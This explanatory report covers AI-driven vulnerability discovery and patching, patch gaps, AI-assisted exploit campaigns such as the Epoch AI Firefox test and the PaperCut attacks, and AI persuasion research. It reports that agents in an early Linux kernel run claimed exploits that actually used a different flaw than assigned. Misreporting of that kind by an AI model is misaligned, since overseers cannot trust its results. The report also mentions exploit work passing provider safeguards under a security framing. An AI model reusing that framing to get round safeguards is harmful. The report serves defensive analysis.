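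Models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, so the system next tries to trigger each reported flaw in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a program from affecting real systems. If the program crashes or reveals private data, the flaw is probably real. A model then writes a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw. To test the patch, the system can repeat the trigger, which should now fail, and run the program's ordinary tests to see whether everything else still works. OpenAI also tells its model to look for related mistakes in case the patch is incomplete, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

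Finally, a person reviews the patch, and the program's *maintainers*, who are responsible for its code, decide whether to accept it. This part is hard to automate because a patch that passes every test may still be incomplete, or may break something the tests don't cover. By contrast, a computer can confirm many flaws by itself, by checking whether the program crashes.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

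The US research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, describes how seven finalists built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code, so they knew how many there were to find.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 per cent found and 25 per cent patched in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

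Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the teams' 11 patches for real flaws were all for Java programs. The teams also found six real flaws in C, the language used to write most operating systems, but patched none of them.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, meaning per successful submission, which could be a patch or only a demonstration that a flaw existed. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. A single team would have spent less, because all seven were searching the same code. The $6,600 figure is well below the largest rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting a single flaw, which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

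### Project Glasswing's backlog

Eight months later, there were far more flaws to fix. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The programme had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that it then expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

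The partners' 10,000 serious vulnerabilities were in their own software, which they could repair themselves. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, lists 2,000 flaws for the internet company Cloudflare, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

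Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Progress was much slower in these projects, which often depend on a few volunteers.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
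| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and just over 1 per cent of the possible serious flaws the model had flagged.

Anthropic says the figure is low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledges that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By contrast, businesses using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. A shortage of maintainers therefore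 explains more of the delay than the difficulty of writing patches.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not document. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Keeping the details of an unpatched flaw secret is normal and sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the totals. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public list of findings and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the list in bulk only twice, which made its dates misleading. VulnCheck still considered AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws, and Mozilla's fixes are good evidence that it is right. It is much harder to tell how many of the open-source flaws have been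 fixed.

### Sending engineers along with the reports

OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which began on 22 June 2026, tries to spare maintainers some of this work. The security company Trail of Bits, which had come second in DARPA's contest, cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers to check the models' findings and help projects fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 written reports. The models had found far more bugs than even this large team could write fixes for in a week.

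OpenAI pays for the programme, which HackerOne has since joined. In *Patch the Planet*, HackerOne promises to judge success by the risk removed instead of the number of reports. This is the right measure, but it is much harder to calculate. Anthropic has also said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

Some of the work should remain useful after the engineers leave. According to OpenAI, they used its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to build a laboratory of fuzzers that test a program in dozens of places, in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. A project can run such a laboratory on each new version of its code.

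### A thousand flaws in the Linux kernel

The Linux *kernel*, the core of the operating system, runs on Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. In mid-October 2026 OpenAI searched it for flaws with a new model, which ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the company used the model to find, confirm and write patches for 948 vulnerabilities that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. As Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out, these flaws do not by themselves let anyone in from the internet.

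Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that agents first selected the 7 per cent of the Linux kernel's 40 million lines that mattered most for security and that an ordinary user could reach. Within 12 hours, other agents had reported 2,308 possible flaws there. The system reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours and then built working exploits for 948. Model use cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 per exploit.

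People still had to check the results. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 used a different flaw from the one assigned. Patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped those 20. OpenAI then added an automatic check for this mistake, and its researchers still review every patch before sending it.

By the end of the ten-day scan and analysis, the kernel's maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing fixes for another 43. People were publicly discussing 299 more. Infobae reports that the maintainers had made this progress on their own. OpenAI's patches were proposals to the maintainers. By early November the company had sent hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious flaws, and was working with its Patch the Planet partners to send the rest.

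The Linux kernel's maintainers seem to be coping. TechSpot (2026) reports that they now fix nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities in each kernel release, up from about 500 per release for several years before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true".

Across all software, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures cited in Enter.co's *OpenAI*. ITPro reports that Google also found the number exploited by attackers was following a similar trend. Some of this growth may reflect better detection, but the figures don't show defenders pulling ahead.

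Attackers also have a cost advantage, because they need only one working exploit, which would cost $1,279 at OpenAI's average price. A defender has to pay for the whole search and then for the repairs. OpenAI warns that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date machine should be assumed to have full control of it. However, one organisation can pay for the search on behalf of everyone who uses Linux.

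### When finding flaws helps defenders

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned the value of looking for flaws. Finding and fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if attackers would otherwise have found the same one. If a program has a huge number of flaws and each searcher finds different ones, attackers probably would not have found the flaw that the defender fixes. Publishing the fix then points them to that flaw before every user has installed the fix.

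Rescorla examined public records for four operating systems to see whether discoveries slowed as the stock of flaws shrank, and found no clear evidence that they did. A year later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) did find a slowdown in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in its original code less and less often. But a falling rate of reports does not mean that few flaws remain. In 2026, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

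If the stock of flaws is finite, a formula shows how much removing flaws helps. If *m* flaws remain in a program and an attacker has a probability *q* of finding each one, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. The table uses invented numbers and starts with 100 flaws.

| Flaws remaining | Attacker succeeds if *q* is 10% | Attacker succeeds if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
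| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |

If a piece of software has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one, removing the first 50 barely reduces the attacker's chance of finding at least one. The attacker still succeeds 65 per cent of the time after defenders have removed 90, but only 10 per cent of the time after they have removed 99. A half-finished repair programme may therefore look useless even if finishing it would be very valuable.

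A tool that helps defenders remove more flaws can still leave attackers better off. If a new model lets defenders remove 95 of 100 flaws instead of 90, but also doubles the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw from 10 to 20 per cent, the attacker's overall chance of success rises slightly, from 65 to 67 per cent. Lohn and Jackson (2022), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared advances of this kind mathematically in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*. They concluded that better discovery tools could help attackers more than defenders, and that installing fixes faster could matter more than automating either patches or exploits.

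### What happens when both sides use the same model

The table assumes that an attacker's chance of finding each flaw does not depend on whether they find the others or on what defenders have already found. This is unrealistic when attackers and defenders use the same AI models. If defenders run a model first and fix what it finds, the ten remaining flaws are mostly ones that it tends to miss. An attacker using the same model might then have a 1 per cent chance of finding each, and would succeed about 10 per cent of the time instead of 65 per cent.

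This helps defenders who search first and fix what they find. However, attackers with the same model are likely to find the flaws that maintainers have yet to fix. An attacker with a better or very different model may find flaws that the defenders' model missed. If most defenders rely on one company's model, they will tend to miss the same flaws. Defenders would be safer searching important code with several models, including the open-weight models that attackers can run.

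The kernel run is some evidence that different searchers now find the same flaws. If the fixed, nearly fixed and publicly discussed flaws do not overlap, other people had already found 403 of OpenAI's 948, or about 43 per cent. Before modern AI tools, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) estimated that outsiders discovered only 5.7 per cent of the secret vulnerabilities in a private collection in a year. The two figures measure different things, and the kernel is an unusually popular target. Even so, Rescorla's objection looks weaker than it did in 2005, because somebody else would now be more likely to find the same flaw as a defender.

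There is less evidence that the stock of flaws is running out. In July OpenAI searched the kernel with GPT-5.6 Sol and found 166 flaws of the same kind for $513,690, according to Enter.co, or about $3,100 each. By October the price per flaw was less than half that, even though maintainers had spent the three months in between strengthening the code. If the stock were nearly exhausted, the price should have risen, but a better model found many flaws that the earlier one had missed. Running the same model again after maintainers have fixed everything it found would be more informative, since a long list of new flaws would mean that plenty remained within its reach.

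### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can also make some kinds of flaw impossible, including flaws nobody has found yet. Many serious vulnerabilities are mistakes in how a program uses memory. In C and C++, a small error can let a program read or write outside the space reserved for a piece of data, which an attacker may be able to use to take control. *Memory-safe languages* such as Rust prevent most of these errors, either because the faulty program cannot be built or because it is stopped before it does damage.

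Google's experience with Android suggests that writing new code in memory-safe languages reduces memory errors even if most of the old code stays in place. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, after its programmers began writing most new code in these languages. Flaws are concentrated in new code because people gradually find and fix the older ones. Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

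This is why prevention matters so much. If programmers add *a* flaws a month and defenders remove a share *r* of the stock of flaws each month, the stock eventually settles at *a*/*r*. With 50 new flaws a month and a removal rate of 10 per cent, that is 500 flaws. Halving the number of new flaws or doubling the removal rate would reduce the stock to 250.

Memory-safe languages do not prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check whether a user is allowed to open a file. *Formal verification* can catch some of these. Programmers write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the code must do, and then prove mathematically that the code meets it. The proof covers every possible input, rather than just the ones an ordinary test tries, and a computer can check each step.

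Proofs have taken a great deal of labour to write. Klein and colleagues (2009) took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small kernel of 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, the Linux kernel would take about 92,000 person-years. AI models could greatly reduce this labour, and the work suits them unusually well because the checking program rejects invalid proofs, whoever wrote them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported work on more than 100 *libraries*, collections of code that other programs reuse. Securing a widely used library protects many products at once, but this number is small compared with the more than 1,000 open-source projects that the company had scanned for flaws by May.

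A valid proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. If a bank's specification requires a program to record every transfer but not to check that the account holder has given permission, a program that lets thieves empty accounts could pass. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, caused by faulty specifications, faulty verification tools and wrong assumptions about the surrounding software. If one AI model writes both the code and the specification, it may make the same mistake in both, so a person who understands the program's purpose still has to read the specification.

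Old code is another obstacle. Nobody may remember exactly what a thirty-year-old program is supposed to do, and its users may depend on behaviour that looks like a mistake. A model can translate the program into Rust, but this may introduce logic errors. If the program controls a water pump, engineers would have to test the replacement on the real equipment, which may be impossible to switch off for long.

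AI models also write new code that contains new flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub's Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, write 1,689 programs for tasks where security mattered, and about 40 per cent were vulnerable. Today's models are far better programmers, but they also help people write much more software. If AI halves the number of flaws per line and triples the amount of code, the number of new flaws will rise by 50 per cent. Developers can offset some of this by having models write in memory-safe languages and by checking the code before release, when they can fix a mistake without sending users an update.

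## Whether fixes reach users in time

A fix to a program already in use protects only the people who install it. It can also put everyone else in more danger, because anyone can compare the old and new versions, and the changed lines tend to show where the flaw is. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it.

An *n-day* is a software flaw that the maker has fixed but some users have not yet patched. A *zero-day* is a flaw that had no fix when somebody found or first used it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains why AI helps attackers more with n-days. A model has to search a whole program to find a zero-day, but for an n-day it mainly has to read two versions of the code and the maker's notes on what changed.

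### How quickly the gap closes

Suppose that every *h* days, half of the machines still exposed install a fix. The share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*). If *h* is 14, then 95 per cent of machines are still exposed after one day, 71 per cent after a week and 25 per cent after four weeks.

An attacker who needs 30 days to write an exploit will therefore find about 23 per cent of machines still vulnerable, while one who needs a single day will find nearly all of them. The faster attacker has about four times as much opportunity to attack, counting every day each machine stays exposed after the exploit is ready. AI can give attackers this advantage without finding any new flaws, by speeding up work that skilled attackers already did.

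Owners can move faster than the example assumes. Hacktron reports that after the PHP flaws of October 2026 became public, the number of vulnerable machines that the security company Wiz could see on the internet fell by about 67 per cent in a week, which means it halved roughly every four and a half days. But nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable at the end of that week. An attacker may need only one vulnerable server, and if an organisation has ten servers and a 5 per cent chance of missing each one, it has a 40 per cent chance of leaving at least one vulnerable.

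These were also among the most publicised flaws of the year, and owners probably patch ordinary ones more slowly. Some machines never get the fix, so the real curve for unpatched machines levels off well above zero.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

With open-source software, a fix can become public before users can install it. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes in the source code before it ships the version that contains them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements so that they do not attract attention.

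*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could use public fixes to attack Firefox users. The researchers gave the model a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model produced a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it and send the file to an attacker. This cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

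No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers presented it as a security exercise. In the past, this kind of attack required a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

An attacker would still face several obstacles to causing real harm. The $1,000 covers only a successful attack after all the preparation was done. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early trials and a realistic offline environment, and a criminal would have to pay for some of that too. As Lambert pointed out, the attacker would also need visitors and a use for their files. Each exploit would lose value quickly because Firefox now gets weekly updates.

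The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

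Keeping source code secret is a weaker defence than it used to be. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from Windows updates, which Microsoft distributes without the source code. Epoch AI has not tested whether open models can do the same.

### October 2026

Microsoft's monthly release fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities, according to the technology site Hackaday. The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number. Microsoft credited AI with finding so many. Attackers were already exploiting only one of them, so defenders had reached most of the flaws first. Installing the fixes takes less work than the count suggests, because a single Windows update contains many of them. Checking that the update does not break anything is harder.

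In early August, Plex fixed four flaws in its program for streaming films from a computer at home. A detailed description of the flaws appeared on 16 October. By the next day, attackers were breaking into servers that had not been updated and using them to mine cryptocurrency.

On 17 October a researcher reported that eight of the secret keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that certifies the identity of websites, could be worked out because the company had generated them wrongly. One was the number 4. Anyone who worked out the keys could have impersonated almost any website. Chrome blocked them within two hours, and nobody has found evidence of misuse.

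The same day, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit two flaws in PHP that nobody had yet announced, according to Moses, Amazon's security chief. Two teams had found the flaws with AI. Calif used OpenAI's models as part of Patch the Planet, and Wiz, which Google owns, used its own tool. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that researchers had suspected this kind of weakness since 2004 but had never built a working attack. Calif's Ryan Austin found the first flaw with a widely available model because he knew PHP's history well enough to tell the model where to look.

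Both teams warned the PHP Foundation privately. Details then leaked onto the forum Hacker News a day before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers rushed out a fix on 21 October. OpenAI announced on the day of the leak that it had found critical flaws in PHP. According to Sundararajan, this spread the news far beyond security specialists. Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions.

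Very few of those attempts are known to have worked. On 26 October the security company Dream Research reported that one campaign had taken full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, two of them at an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto's researchers verified the results. Wiz had seen no complete attack succeed in its own data.

Two more fixes came out on 21 October. One closed a hole in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code. The hole dated back to 2014 and had the highest possible severity score. The other fix was for Brotli, a compression program from Google that many other products contain. The table separates what people disclosed from what attackers tried and achieved, as of the end of October.

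| Flaw | Fix or block | Attacks attempted | Confirmed compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | From 17 October, widespread after disclosure | 24 firewalls and a management server |
| Brotli | 21 October | Yes | Few public details; one recorded attack failed in all 50 laboratory replays |
| GitLab, new flaw | 21 October | None reported | None reported |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | Yes | One target, Alpine Linux, found no sign of success but could not rule it out |
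| Plex | Early August | From 17 October | Yes, number unpublished |
| eMudhra keys | 17 October | None reported | None reported |

People online called the month "Black October" and many blamed AI. AI did help find the PHP flaws and many of Microsoft's, but there is little evidence that it played a part in the attacks themselves. Dream Research saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the firewall attacker's server, but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The eMudhra keys, the Plex attacks, and the GitLab and Brotli flaws in Hacktron's review of the month have no known link to AI. The Daily Dot reports that the online discussion also included the backup program AOMEI Backupper. Attackers had tampered with its update servers between April and July, with no reported use of AI.

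### What November added

Stronger evidence about attackers came in mid-November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, a system Google's analysts found on a server its operator had left open to the internet. The system compared popular web applications before and after a fix, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers do all of this "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had broken into real systems, though not necessarily through this automated process.

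On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing security. Criminals had been using it since at least August against banks, government bodies, healthcare providers and energy companies. Such tools still leave obvious traces, so defenders have a chance to catch them.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes the most worrying case, which began on 31 August. One person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack PaperCut, a program that manages printers in schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and reached their first victim in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

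Those figures come from the security company GreyNoise, and Ezra and Zhang published them in the newsletter of the investment firm a16z. Google is slightly more cautious and calls the campaign probably AI-assisted, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. The campaign is still better evidence of harm than anything in October, because it involved real victims, a recent fix and an open model. It also suggests that September was less quiet than Lambert believed when he wrote on 6 October.

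Attackers' use of zero-days also rose, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August, though a single month is weak evidence of a trend. AI has also created tedious work for defenders. After PHP's fix came out, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security staff had to check them.

### The people who have to install fixes

Each version of a program that people still use needs its own fix. PHP's official release did not cover older versions, so volunteers such as the programmer Ondřej Surý provided fixes for those. The security of millions of websites may depend on whether a few people have time to do this work when a fix is needed.

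Fixes must then pass through the manufacturers whose products contain the faulty code. The owners of the 24 firewalls may not have known that the devices ran PHP. By 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed, and was still investigating 354, whose owners could do little except wait or disconnect them.

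Even experts make mistakes when updating software. Alpine Linux, which produces an operating system, installed the wrong version of GitLab before attackers targeted it. Its next update did not fix the vulnerability either, because GitLab had included that fix only in its official packages and Alpine used a different package.

Water utilities have fewer experts. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes operators of essential services as short of money, staff and time. Stopping a pump to install an update is often impractical, and the supplier may refuse to support a machine that the utility has changed.

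Hospitals face the same difficulty with scanners and laboratory equipment. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had published a fix. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so the hospitals could have installed the fix but had not.

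Some equipment may never be fully fixed. A flaw in Broadcom's WiFi chips lets someone in the street take over a router without its password. Broadcom issued an incomplete fix in 2018, and owners of the older chips are unlikely ever to get a full one. Quentin Kaiser, who studied the flaw, estimates that Belgium alone has more than one and a half million affected devices. Many belong to internet providers, so customers cannot update them.

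### Automatic updates

For most people, the best remedy is to apply fixes without requiring them to decide. If automatic updates cut the halving time from 14 days to 2, the share of machines still exposed after a week falls from 71 per cent to 9 per cent. The eMudhra case went so well because browser makers could push out a block without asking anyone. GitLab likewise fixed the service it runs for customers before it announced the flaw, but organisations running their own copy had to apply the fix themselves.

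Automatic updates also carry risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals and airports. The AOMEI attackers used the update system itself to deliver malicious software. Suppliers can limit accidents by sending an update to a small share of machines first, but the rest stay exposed while they wait. Speed is clearly worth the risk for a browser or a phone, but not for a ventilator, where somebody has to test the update first.

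Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 until October 2027. The updates help people who cannot afford a new computer and protect others from attacks launched through their old ones. Governments could ask more suppliers to do the same for old products that are still common.

### Keeping a flaw quiet until the fix is ready

In *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and both keep it secret until a fix is ready. PHP's leak shows how fragile this secrecy is. The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know and the number of days they wait. If 50 people know about a flaw and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it on any day, the chance of a leak is 78 per cent over 30 days and 22 per cent over five.

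Attackers may not need a full leak. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. A vague public warning to expect an important update could therefore help attackers as well as administrators. It would help to keep flaws secret for less time and among fewer people, and to have fixes ready to ship on the day they become visible. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes out of public code until release, and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private would be awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers are used to reviewing each other's changes in public.

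The US government now has a central clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for reporting flaws that AI has found. The Treasury helps to run it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A clearinghouse could stop ten companies from sending the same report to one overworked maintainer. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) favours the existing decentralised system, led by companies and researchers, and warns that a state-run one could be captured by the firms it deals with. A central list of unfixed flaws would also be a very attractive target for theft, so Gold Eagle should hold as few details as it can for as short a time as possible.

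### Fixing the most dangerous flaws first

An organisation that cannot install every fix can start with the flaws that attackers are known to use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency, keeps a public list of them. Microsoft fixed more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in the first ten months of 2026, but only 26 Microsoft flaws were added to the list in that time, few enough for a small hospital to manage.

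However, the list is necessarily late. Amazon saw the first PHP attack on 17 October, and CISA added the flaws on 26 October. Attackers who can produce an exploit within a day or two will do more of their damage before a flaw is listed. A small team would do better to start with the list and also install critical fixes immediately on anything that faces the internet, listed or not. Amazon advises thinking in hours instead of weeks for those systems.

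Old equipment that nobody can fix should not be reachable from the internet. Palo Alto Networks saw attacks on firewalls whose management page was open to the whole internet, which few owners need. Closing that page costs almost nothing and protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. A water utility can put its pump controls on a separate network, with one closely guarded connection for engineers who work remotely. An attacker who gets through that connection will still find the old flaws, so isolation gives the utility time to replace the equipment but doesn't remove the need to replace it.

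CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for every business to strengthen its defences within months and for the government to help decide which flaws to fix first. CISA is the obvious agency to help with that decision, but Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it was missing from the White House's new AI security work in early October.

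### A warning and a billion dollars

In late August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, warned that there was little time left to strengthen defences before AI-driven attacks became more widespread. Many of these companies sell security products, so they stood to benefit from the warning. It was still right, and the PaperCut campaign began within days. But schools could have learned nothing from it except that they needed to act quickly.

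OpenAI followed on 3 September with its promise of a billion dollars. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. They can use OpenAI's models to examine old code, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test fixes. OpenAI is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among thousands of US public bodies. The pilot will provide training and direct help to an initial group.

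The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, and the company wants recipients to use it within six months. Credit is much more useful to an open-source maintainer, who can change the code, than to a utility whose pump controller runs software that only the supplier can change. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so even if all of it went to them, each would get about $20,000 of AI use and still have nobody to install the fixes. The training may therefore do more good than the credit. Hospitals get little attention in the plan, although public hospitals are among MS-ISAC's members. OpenAI could show whether the programme works by publishing how many flaws recipients fixed and how long each fix took, instead of how much credit they used.

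### Who answers for an attack

The White House's AI task force, which President Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, met on 12 November and discussed the legal consequences of an attack. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that it is encouraging regulators not to punish companies when AI overwhelms their defences, on the grounds that precautions that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says the liability relief would last 12 months and that the government could extend it.

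Accounts differ on who would benefit from the relief. Shorouk News describes it as an incentive for AI companies to report incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says the task force discussed ways for critical infrastructure providers to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The case for protecting people who report attacks is strong. If the first school hit by the PaperCut attack had reported it immediately, others could have disconnected their servers, but a school that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. Protecting everyone whose defences failed is a much worse idea. A company that ignored a fix for two months could blame AI, which regulators would struggle to disprove, and companies would have less reason to hire staff to install fixes. Regulators could limit relief to organisations that reported promptly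 and had already dealt with the flaws on CISA's list. This would reward the two things that help most, and a small organisation could do both.

Advice to regulators would not stop customers from suing, and it would not replace the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that monitor their networks for attacks and share what they find. The act expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

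## Whether defences against mass disinformation work

A software company can send every user the same fix, but nobody can do the same for people who already believe a false story. Most defences against disinformation therefore try to stop it from spreading or help people recognise it. They face three separate problems: persuasive messages, false content that looks real, and large numbers of fake accounts. A defence against one may do nothing about the others, because a persuasive message may contain nothing fake, and a political party can publish a fake video under its own name.

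### How persuasive AI models are

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and two other universities, first published in June. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

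The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The researchers told the AI models to provide a lot of information. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study of 19 models and over 76,000 people in which this strategy worked best.

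| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models shifted agreement by about 13 points. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

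The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters.

The most worrying result for disinformation is that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views shifted, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could also barely tell when the other side was making things up, so a campaign may lose little by lying.

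In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI model gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser about 7 pence more.

### From an experiment to an electorate

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to read and reply for a quarter of an hour, whereas voters can scroll past persuasive messages. The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, nor was the effect of either the AI or the humans on donations.

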